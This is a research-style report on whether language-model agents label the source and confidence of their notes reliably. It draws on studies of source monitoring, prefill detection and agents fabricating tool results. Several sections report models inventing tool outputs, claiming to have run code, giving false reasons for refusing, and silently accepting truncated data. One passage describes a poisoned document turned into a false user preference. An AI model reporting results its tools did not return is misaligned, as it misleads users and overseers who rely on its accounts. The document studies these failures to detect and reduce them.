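# Whether language models can reliably label the source and confidence of their own notes

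## What the labels on an agent's notes claim

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step, it requests an action, such as a database query or a web search, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Agents that work for hours or days keep notes for themselves. Some developers ask the model to label each note with its source and how likely it is to be true. These labels matter because an agent that reads the note later may have no other way to judge whether it is reliable.

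The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the model's tool calls, stores its notes and assembles the text it receives at each step. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, with a separate log of everything that happened. The most relevant part of such a record here is the *tool log*, which lists each tool call with its arguments, output and time. The harness writes the tool log and the model writes the notes, so the two can conflict.

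### Why an agent depends on what it wrote

A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at one step, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, Isabella He (2026) ran an agent that read eight long reviews of organisms used in aging research. By the last step its context held 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from the text of the reviews. The model had a window of a million tokens, but the 200,000-token window of earlier models would have stopped the task midway. *Context engineering* also warns that even in a large window, a model recalls early details less well as the window fills.

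Developers therefore shorten the history. *Compaction* replaces a long working history with something shorter, often a summary the model writes; He calls it "lossy by design". A lighter method, tool-result clearing, deletes old tool outputs but keeps the record that the calls took place. Neither carries anything into a new session, which starts blank. To keep information between sessions, the agent needs storage outside the window. A typical example is Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a persistent directory of files that the model creates, reads, updates and deletes. Below, a *note* means any sentence or record the model writes for its own later use, whether in such a file, in a compaction summary or in a handover to another agent.

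An experiment by Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, shows how much one note can affect performance. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts with no information about the rules, and in 95.8% with the designer's statement of them, which was at most 300 characters long. Notes written by agents helped less. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds with its full history to a chain of eight agents that each played one round and inherited only a 300-character note. By the end, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four rounds. In one of the games, the chain's notes filled up with guesses about what had ended earlier rounds.

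An agent that inherits such a note would benefit from knowing which lines are guesses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues more generally that an agent acting on a memory has to weigh its *provenance*, meaning where the information came from and what happened to it on the way.

### Five sources and a degree of confidence

A *source label* is a mark on a note that gives the way the model obtained its content. Five labels cover most cases:

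- *Observed*: a tool returned the content and the note restates it.
- *Told*: a person or another agent stated it in a message.
- *Inferred*: the model concluded it from things it had observed or heard.
- *Recalled from training*: the model learned it before the task began, and nothing in the task supplied it.
- *Assumed*: the model took it as given in order to get on, without evidence.

Many languages mark distinctions of this kind in their grammar. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* surveys 418 languages. Of these, 237 have grammatical markers for the evidence behind a statement, and 71 of those mark both direct and indirect evidence. A speaker of Eastern Pomo, a Californian language, puts one ending on the verb for "burned" for direct knowledge and another for hearsay. English speakers can instead use *hedges*, words such as "probably" or "reportedly" that mark a claim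 as uncertain or second-hand. Hedges are optional, so the reader of an English note without them can't tell whether the writer saw something, was told it or guessed.

Recent designs for agents make similar distinctions. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) borrows categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. If an email search returns three emails from Alice, the claim that she sent three is direct tool output, while the claim that she seems worried about the deadline is an inference from what she wrote. Basu counts a claim found on a web page as testimony. Two of the five labels could apply here, because the agent *observed* the page but the page's author *told* it the claim. The right label depends on whether the note asserts what the page says or the claim itself.

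In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) give stored claims roles such as observed event, attributed report, derivation, model prior and hypothesis, which map roughly onto the five labels. They also restrict how claims move between roles. A user's message can support an attributed report but never an observed event, and a claim that depends on the model's prior knowledge can never be stored as an observed event, however often the agent retrieves and restates it.

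The *confidence label* is a separate mark that gives, in words or as a percentage, how likely the note is to be true. Labels in words can be checked only if the words have fixed meanings. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It reserves the word "confidence" for the strength of the basis for a judgment, and forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. A confidence label on an agent's note corresponds to what the standards call likelihood.

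### A shop, a log and five notes

In this invented example, an agent manages the stock of a small grocery. One morning the harness records three queries and a message from the owner.

| Entry | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, 09:02 | Query: oat milk in stock | Complete: 12 cartons |
| B, 09:03 | Query: open orders with suppliers | 60 orders matched; the output stopped after 30, none of them for oat milk |
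| C, 09:05 | Query: product sheet for oat milk | Failed: the call timed out with no output |
| D, 09:11 | Message from the owner | "The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays now." |

The agent then writes five notes for the next session. Each could carry the right label or a wrong one.

| Note | Right label | A wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop has 12 cartons of oat milk. | observed (A) | inferred |
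| 2. No oat milk is on order. | inferred (B) | observed |
| 3. Unopened oat milk keeps for about nine months. | recalled from training | observed |
| 4. The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays. | told (D) | observed |
| 5. The Thursday van will come before the shop opens. | assumed | told |

Note 2 is the misleading one. The agent ran a query that returned rows, and none of the rows it saw mentioned oat milk. But half the orders never reached the model, so "no oat milk is on order" goes beyond what it saw. Basu gives claims of absence their own category for a related reason. To confirm one, the checker has to find that the tool returned an empty result, and query B returned rows.

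Note 3 fails differently. Nine months may well be right for oat milk in general, but the label "observed" means that somebody read a product sheet, and nobody did. *Fabrication* means stating as fact something that no source available to the model supports, so here the label would be the fabricated part.

### Truth, source and confidence come apart

Whether a note is labeled correctly is a separate question from whether it is true. If two cartons leaked last week and nobody updated the stock system, Note 1 is false, but "observed" is still the right label because the tool did return 12. Note 2 would be true if the 30 unseen orders contained no oat milk either, but "observed" would still be the wrong label. Likewise, in He and Yu's formal model, support for a claim does not imply that it is true, and lack of support does not imply that it is false.

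A note's source doesn't determine how much confidence it deserves either. If the shop held 12 cartons and has sold 3, the inference that 9 remain deserves more trust than a direct reading from a stock system that often lags by a day. Some designs keep things simple by recording confidence for only some notes. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for agents that stores facts and opinions separately and gives only the opinions a confidence score, between 0 and 1. The design addresses the paper's opening complaint that existing systems blur evidence and inference, but it leaves no place to record that a stock count is unreliable.

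Each part of a labelled note needs its own check. Counting the cartons tests the content of note 1, and reading the log tests its source label. Testing the confidence label takes many notes, because a single note marked 70% can turn out false even if 70% was the right confidence. The test measures *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that turn out true. If the labels are well calibrated, about seven in ten of the notes marked 70% should be true.

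### How to score the labels

An examiner can score source labels one by one if they know the true source, either from the log or because they planted it. They usually do this with a table that compares the assigned labels with the true ones. Here are the five notes, each entered twice, once with its right label and once with its wrong one.

| True source | Assigned: observed | Assigned: told | Assigned: inferred | Assigned: recalled | Assigned: assumed |
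|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | note 1, right | – | note 1, wrong | – | – |
| Told | note 4, wrong | note 4, right | – | – | – |
| Inferred | **note 2, wrong** | – | note 2, right | – | – |
| Recalled | note 3, wrong | – | – | note 3, right | – |
| Assumed | – | note 5, wrong | – | – | note 5, right |

The error in bold in this table, labeling an inference as an observation, does the most harm because it removes the reason to check again. If the agent labels note 1 "inferred", a later session reruns the stock query and loses a few seconds. If it labels note 2 "observed", a later session treats the open orders as checked and buys more oat milk. The shop then gets a double delivery if one of the 30 unseen orders was for oat milk. Basu calls the error in bold "inference-as-fact" and lists it among the ways agents go wrong.

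For this reason a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a model labels 100 notes "observed", when 80 are observations and 20 are inferences. Its accuracy is 80%, but its labels are worthless. Two other figures show the problem. The share of inferences labelled "observed" is 100%, and the share of notes labelled "observed" that were observations is 80%, which is what a reader would have expected without any labels.

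### Where a label can go wrong

A label can be wrong from the moment the model assigns it, for example when the model writes "observed" even though query B's truncated output is in its context.

A label can also start out right and get lost when the model rewrites the note. Compaction rewrites notes within a task. Between tasks, many systems run *consolidation*, which rewrites conversations or older notes into short stored facts. A rewrite can easily shorten "no oat milk on order, going by the first 30 of 60 orders" to "no oat milk on order", which drops the hedge. He and Yu describe a worse case, in which an agent reads an untrusted document containing the claim that the user prefers to disclose data publicly. Consolidation turns this claim into a line in the user's profile, and some sessions later the agent tells the user that they asked for public disclosure.

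Finally, a label may be impossible to check because its source is no longer available. After tool-result clearing, the 30 rows of query B are no longer in the context window. Whether anyone can recover them depends on the harness. Anthropic's engineers write that compacted messages are "recoverable only if they are stored". Even a stored log helps little if the note has no *lineage*, the links back to every source and earlier note that went into it. Without those links, a reader who finds three notes in agreement cannot tell whether they rest on three sources or one.

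The first of these failures raises the hardest question, which is whether a model that invents facts also mislabels them. A model might make up a shelf life but still label it "recalled from training", so the reader would know to check it. But the model writes the label by the same process that wrote the fact, and an invented figure labeled "observed" looks like any other note. If wrong facts tend to have wrong labels, the labels fail in the cases where readers need them.

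The other question is who should write the label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, separates links that the harness records as it runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares itself. It ranks the declared links weakest, because a citation that an agent supplies may not support the claim beside it. That favours having the harness write the label, since it has a record that query C failed and can block the label "observed" on anything that cites that query. Note 2 is harder for the harness to label. The log contains a query and 30 rows, and somebody still has to judge whether "no oat milk is on order" restates those rows or goes beyond them.

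One compromise is to divide the note. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted work, includes a sample handover in two parts. The first holds what software can record without judgment, such as the files changed and the last test command. The second holds the previous agent's account of how it understood the problem, what evidence it saw, and what it was still unsure of. The next agent receives both and has to decide how far to believe the second.

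## Whether a model can tell its own words from what it was given

Of the five source labels, "observed" and "told" mark content that reached the model from outside, and the other three mark content that the model supplied. A model that confuses these two groups can't assign the individual labels correctly. Psychologists have studied this distinction in people for more than forty years, and researchers recently adapted one of their tests to language models.

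### How people judge where a memory came from

People sometimes can't say whether they locked the front door or only thought about locking it. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term *reality monitoring* for deciding whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. They proposed that memories of real events tend to have more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the thinking that produced them. In their account, people judge a memory's source by which kind it resembles.

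Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay widened this account in 1993 into the *source-monitoring framework*, which also covers telling two outside sources apart, such as remembering which of two friends told a story. In this framework, people judge a memory's source from the memory's qualities, not from a stored tag that names the source. They usually do this quickly and without noticing.

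A thought that comes to mind without effort leaves few traces of thinking, so people can mistake it for something they perceived. For example, many people who hear a list such as "bed, rest, awake, dream" later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on it.

### The cues a model has

While a conversation is in its context window, a language model has something like a stored source tag for each message. The harness wraps each message in markers that give its role: system, user, tool or assistant (the model itself). Position also helps, since a tool's output follows the call that requested it, and the text is still available to reread. A simple program could find the source of any sentence by looking back to the last role marker.

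These cues disappear when text leaves the conversation. A compaction summary puts the user's statements, the tools' results and the model's conclusions under a single role marker. A note saved to a memory file comes back as the output of a file-reading tool, whatever its original source. When the grocery agent opens its notes the next morning, "no oat milk is on order" appears in a tool result, even though the agent inferred it.

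Many models make poor use of role markers even when they are present. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short description in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, and asked the model who had written it. Only 7 of 25 open-weight models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant message than for the others. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. The models had not written any of the descriptions, so the experiment tests whether they read the role marker, not whether they recognize their own work. The test is relevant to agents because the conversation is their record of what they wrote.

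Li and colleagues also found that 13 of the 25 models represented the assistant's version of a message differently from the other two versions. These 13 included all seven models that recognized their own messages. The other six represented the difference but didn't use it to answer the question. When the researchers overwrote a small part of this representation, the models stopped labeling their own messages as theirs. The reverse edit made them label the user's messages as their own at least some of the time.

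General ability, as measured by a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, didn't predict which models could recognize their own words. Qwen3.6-27B lacked the internal distinction even though it shares its architecture with Qwen3.8-27B. The ability can also be fragile. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally puts an empty reasoning block before assistant messages. Without that block, and with reasoning turned off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A harness developer could easily remove the block to save space.

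Commercial models from 2026 have a related weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judge who sent a message partly from its wording and formatting, so a misleading conversation can fool them even when the true markers are in place.

### A memory test with word pairs

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the human experiments. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or, if that word was blank, supplied its own. The model also rated how closely the two words were related, judged whether the second word was "external" (given) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence in that judgment from 1 to 6. The pairs came from 36 false-memory lists of the "bed, rest, awake"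 kind, which the researchers had also used with people.

The six models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025 and were small or old by the standards of July 2026, when the study appeared. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model that uses about 17 billion parameters at a time. The results may not carry over to the frontier models that run most demanding agents.

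The experiments differed in how much the model had to carry forward:

- *Single-Turn*: the model gave all four answers in one response.
- *Trial-Chain*: the model gave the four answers one at a time, over four turns.
- *Episodic-Chain*: the model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs. A separate test then showed it the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from.

#### With the word still in view

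In the first two arrangements, every model correctly labeled all of its own words. A model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, so showing that a model can tell the two sources apart also requires testing it on the given words. Llama 3.3 labeled 94.4% of those correctly in Single-Turn and 100% in Trial-Chain. The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma labeled only 47.9% correctly in Trial-Chain, mislabeling about half of the given words as its own.

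Many errors began when a model wrote a different word from the one in the prompt, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. The same small Gemma did this on 63.2% of given words in Single-Turn. Misreading was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment. For words that a model copied correctly, estimated average accuracy was about 91% or higher for every model with a reliable estimate. But in Trial-Chain, the small Gemma copied nearly 90% of the words correctly and labeled only 53.5% of those as given.

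The scoring of misread words bears on whether a model that invents facts also invents their labels. Suppose the prompt supplies "butter" and the model writes "toast". The study counts "external" as the right answer because the prompt did supply a word. But the model made up "toast", so "internal" is the accurate label. The model had only two answers to choose from, so whenever a misread word counted as a source error, the model had labeled it "internal". So with the text in view, models often invented a word and correctly labeled it as their own.

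#### After a delay

In the Episodic-Chain, the advantage for the models' own words reversed, and on average the models labeled 66% of given words and 48% of their own words correctly. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback the gap was wider, at 76% for given words and 38% for their own. Since there were only two labels, the 38% means that the models leaned toward "external". People make the same error on similar word pairs, mistaking words they imagined for words they saw.

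The reported accuracies can be turned into the share of each kind of word that the models labeled "external":

| What the model had done earlier | Labeled "external", no feedback | Labeled "external", with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the given word correctly | 79% | 53% |
| Wrote a different word from the given one | 68% | 59% |
| Filled a blank with its own word | 62% | 43% |

If the labels had matched the sources, the top row would be close to 100% and the bottom row close to 0%. The models no longer avoided source errors on words they copied correctly. Even without feedback, they labeled about a fifth of these words as their own. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the delay weakens source monitoring itself and that misreading can't explain the errors.

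The middle row changes the answer about invented content. After the delay, models that had replaced a given word with their own usually said that the prompt had supplied it. In an agent's notes, that would be a fabrication labeled "observed". But the models gave the same label to most words, including those they had openly made up to fill a blank. The labels therefore contained little information about the source, and fabrication in particular doesn't seem to have corrupted them.

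Signal detection theory offers a way to measure that information separately from a model's lean toward one answer. Let *H* be the share of its own words that a model labels "internal", and *F* the share of given words that it labels "internal". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the model labels both kinds of word alike. A *d′* of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct on each kind, if the model favors neither answer. Without feedback, most of the models scored near 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20.

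Feedback helped some models and harmed others. Llama 3.3 rose to 2.28 on the shorter list, while the small Gemma fell to −0.95, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. Feedback also made misreading more common across the models as a group. A working agent rarely gets such feedback on its labels unless the harness checks them.

The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. In the delayed test, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. When feedback made Llama 3.3 more accurate on the shorter list, it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones, because it expressed different levels of confidence for the two sources.

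#### How far the result extends to agents

The earlier turns stayed in the conversation during the delayed test, so a model still had access to the answer, unlike a person in a memory experiment. The poor scores suggest that models can fail to use a record even when it is available.

Another possible explanation is that the early word pairs may have fallen outside the context window in longer runs. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and left the context length at its default, which has often been only a few thousand tokens. Most models were near chance even on the short list, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but the study doesn't rule it out.

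The source of a single word is also harder to identify than that of most items in an agent's notes. A stock count looks like database output, and a file name usually comes from a directory listing. These cues could help a model judge the source, much as sensory detail helps people. They could also mislead it, since an invented stock count looks as much like database output as a real one.

### Words inserted into the model's own turn

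Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue from there, a technique called *prefilling*. The role marker then labels the developer's words as the model's, so a model that detects the insertion must be using some other cue.

The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested whether Claude models can tell their own words from words inserted into their answers. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model typically said it was an accident. He repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then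 said the word was an accident less often, and in the published examples it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect.

The model thus seems to check a word against an internal trace of what it was about to say, which is closer to a real record of authorship than a role marker is. But when Lindsey tampered with the trace, the model gave the wrong source and a plausible story to support it. Explaining where a note's content came from therefore doesn't by itself make the note more reliable.

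In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered a question and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Asked in one case to think of a food, it chose one freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced its internal representation of the question with that of a request to describe haggis, and the model reported that its own answer was a prefill. Swaps like this produced false reports in all eight topics they tried. The swap could work even when they made it just before the model reported, so the model evidently reached its verdict at that point by comparing the answer with the question, much as people infer a source from the qualities of a memory.

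The same experiments found that chat models are much less uncertain about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. In Llama, this effect and the model's explicit reports of authorship relied on different mechanisms. So a model may process its own text differently and still give the wrong answer about who wrote it.

In a separate test, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an artificially added concept, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Latent Introspection* (2026) later found signs of the same ability in open-weight Qwen and Llama models, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection, although the same document helped one of the Qwen models.

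*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether frontier models can detect inserted text. The researchers asked models questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never said that its own text had been inserted. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

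The results were less orderly on realistic transcripts. When given records of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost all of them as not its own, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to label successful runs as its own than failed ones. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added also affected the answers. An agent with GPT-5.2's bias might attribute its failed steps to someone else when it writes up a long task.

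Models also rarely mention what they can detect unless asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they seldom did. Asking a model to label every note at least prompts it to consider the source.

### Recognizing its own writing

When an agent opens a note from an earlier session, the internal activity that produced the note is gone, so the writing style may be the only clue left to who wrote it.

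Style is a weak clue when the other possible authors are also language models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the study's baseline of 90%, and most of them rarely claimed any text as their own. When they had to name the author from a list of ten models, they did little better than chance. In a pilot for *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people scored 100% on a self-recognition task, while most of the 18 models in the benchmark scored well below people on self-awareness as a whole.

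Llama 3.1 70B did much better in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026). Shown one-sentence summaries of news articles, it claimed to have written its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed summaries by people. But it was about as likely to claim summaries by the base model, the version from before chat training. G. then had Llama write summaries in different characters. Reading them later as its ordinary self, it claimed the librarian's with a probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05, because it was recognizing a familiar voice.

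That creates a problem when several agents run on the same model and share a file of notes, because their notes are all written in the same style. An agent that judges by style could easily mistake another agent's guess for something it had established itself, when the right label would be "told".

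## Reports of tool results that the tools did not return

If the grocery agent labels its note on shelf life "observed", the label covers a value that no tool returned. An agent can end up with a note like this in three ways:

| What happened | In the shop | What the tool log holds |
|---|---|---|
| The call never ran, but the agent reports a result | The agent gives a stock count without querying the stock system | No entry |
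| The call failed and the agent invented a value | The agent gives a shelf life after query C timed out | An entry with an error |
| The call returned damaged or incomplete data and the agent accepted it | The agent reads 30 of 60 orders in query B and reports on all of them | An entry with real rows |

These cases get harder to catch from top to bottom. A simple program can find a missing entry or an error status. In the last case, the call succeeded and the log contains the rows, so the note looks well supported.

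### Calls that never ran

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, the model tended to defend them with more invented detail. Transluce suggested that part of the cause might be that o3 couldn't see its own reasoning from earlier turns, and so no longer had the information it needed when users asked how it had reached an answer.

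*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often 13 models, none newer than 2025, made up tool results while handling requests with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still reported a result or a completed action. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model. These figures are minimums because the counting rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged.

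Much of the problem came from the harness. The model had to write a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer:" when it was done. If a reply contained both lines, the harness took the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. The harness executed no tool calls in 469 runs with commercial models. In 462 of those, the model had written both lines in one reply, requesting data and then answering from a guess at what the data would be.

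The same model can behave differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it could use *native function calling*, in which the model sends its calls in a separate structured format. Gurram recommends that format, or a harness that stops the model after each action or rejects any final answer that follows an action it hasn't run. All three work without making the model more honest. But GPT-4o never fabricated a result in 50 runs in this harness, so the harness can't be the whole explanation.

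People who see only the answer have trouble spotting these cases. Three annotators judged a sample of the answers against short descriptions of the tasks, and Gurram compared their verdicts with those of a program that replayed the tools. The program could score 85 of the runs and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling a tool, and the annotators had accepted it. A harness that checks the log for a tool call would catch all eight, and Basu's signed records of tool calls serve the same purpose.

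Claude Mythos Preview does better than two earlier models when a tool is missing altogether. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests of a new model), reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the prompts that required a capability it didn't have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call followed by a fake result. A model that later summarizes such a conversation will find what looks like a tool result and could mistakenly label it "observed".

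### Calls that returned nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or a stock quantity. They required the model to call a tool that always returned something unusable, even on retries.

In one request, the user asks for the balance of an account. The tool returns the status "ok" and, where the balance should be, the string "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds:

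- *Honest report*: the model withholds the balance and explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- *Unfaithful refusal*: the model withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as not being able to access account balances. The tool exists to access them.
- *Hedged response*: the model passes on "#Zx!!" and warns that it may be corrupted.
- *Fabrication*: the model states a balance without any warning. It may invent one, such as $4,182.30, or present "#Zx!!" as the balance.

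The *dishonest rate* is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The main results cover the 688 requests that the tool's description clearly allowed, because a model that claims it can't access the value may be right on the other requests.

Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One short prompt, of the kind a company might deploy, included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. Removing the instruction lowered the rate to 10.17%, so the instruction accounted for only some of the dishonesty.

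The most important factor was whether the tool reported an error when it failed. A *signalled* failure carries an error status, while an *unsignalled* failure carries the status "ok" but no usable value.

| What the tool returned | Signalled? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | no | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text | no | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | no | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | no | 14.0% |
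| An empty result | no | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | no | 3.5% |
| A server error | yes | 0.0% |
| A timeout | yes | 0.0% |

The 45.3% covers more than made-up balances. An answer that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" also counts as a fabrication, but the tool did return that string, so a note repeating it could correctly be labeled "observed". An outdated value presented as current counts too, and a note repeating it could also correctly be labeled "observed", though it would be missing the date.

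Only one of 5,111 responses was hedged. When the model passed on a doubtful value, it almost never added a warning such as "apparently" or "may be corrupted", so readers can't take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was good.

Sethi and colleagues also tested the prompts from three popular kits for building agents. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. They read the prompts of nine kits, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. CrewAI's prompt also had the most forceful wording requiring a final answer.

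Three other models, all small or open-weight, showed the same pattern. A larger Gemini model sorted the responses, and its work was checked against only 30 responses labeled by one person. The gap between 0% and 45.3% is too wide for sorting errors to explain, but small differences between the rows may not mean much.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

Each of Sethi's tests requires one value from one tool. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested longer tasks that needed two to seven tool calls. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers made a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the right answer, so an agent that met a locked file, for example, might find the same figures elsewhere.

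The researchers ran each of four agents 525 times with a planned fault, for 2,100 runs in all. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or said it couldn't get the data.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
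| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

A more capable agent doesn't necessarily fabricate less often when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's and a third of the much weaker Llama 8B's.

Agents fabricated most often when tools returned partial data, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. It correctly added the numbers the tool returned, but made up the claim that they covered all the rows.

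Source labels work poorly in this case. The total should be labeled "inferred" rather than "observed", because the agent calculated it, but "inferred" doesn't show that half the data is missing. The note about oat milk orders in the grocery example has the same problem. A label would reveal it only if it recorded how much of the data the agent saw.

Truncated results were among the least likely to cause misreporting in Sethi and colleagues' tests, but the most likely to in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. Sethi and colleagues cut the text off before the requested value, which left the model with nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows for the model to produce an answer.

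#### Accepting data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents tended to fabricate early, rather than after repeated failures had left them without options. When a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers call this *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts the damaged data the first time it sees it, reports no problem, and bases its answer on it.

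When tool calls failed visibly and permanently, agents that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. The agents that retried three or more times still solved only 10.9% of their tasks, and they mostly ended by reporting that the data was unavailable.

A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because the researchers kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. So the content of the response affects whether the agent fabricates. It is far from the only influence, since the type of fault explained about 6% of the variance in fabrication across the main runs and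 the choice of model about 4%.

The 16.0% is also a reason not to generalize Sethi's zero to longer tasks. In a short exchange with one failed call, the model reported every signalled failure honestly. In a longer task, an agent that hits an error tries another approach and can make mistakes there. Kaynar and colleagues probably count some of these ordinary mistakes, when stated confidently, as fabrication.

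Agents are just as trusting of valid data returned for the wrong query. In Gurram's main experiment, the software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for instance from London to Manchester. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and agents rarely repeated the call with the correct argument. If an agent recorded Manchester's temperature in a note about London, the figure would still have come from a tool, so someone would have to compare the note with the arguments in the log as well as the output to catch the mistake.

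### Instructions, reasoning and checks in code

Kaynar and colleagues reran the whole set of tasks with several changes to see which of them reduced fabrication.

| Change | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data | Correct, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% |
| No written reasoning before each action | 25.6% | 52% | 45.5% |
| An instruction to report missing data and never fabricate | 13.7% | 40% | 44.9% |
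| Monitor, with the final answer checked by code alone | 13.4% | 40.7% | 54.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% | 56.3% |

The instruction helped when a tool returned an explicit error. For example, fabrication after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help when a tool returned partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can't identify its report as fabricated. Written reasoning gives the agent a chance to detect them, which would explain why removing it made the results so much worse.

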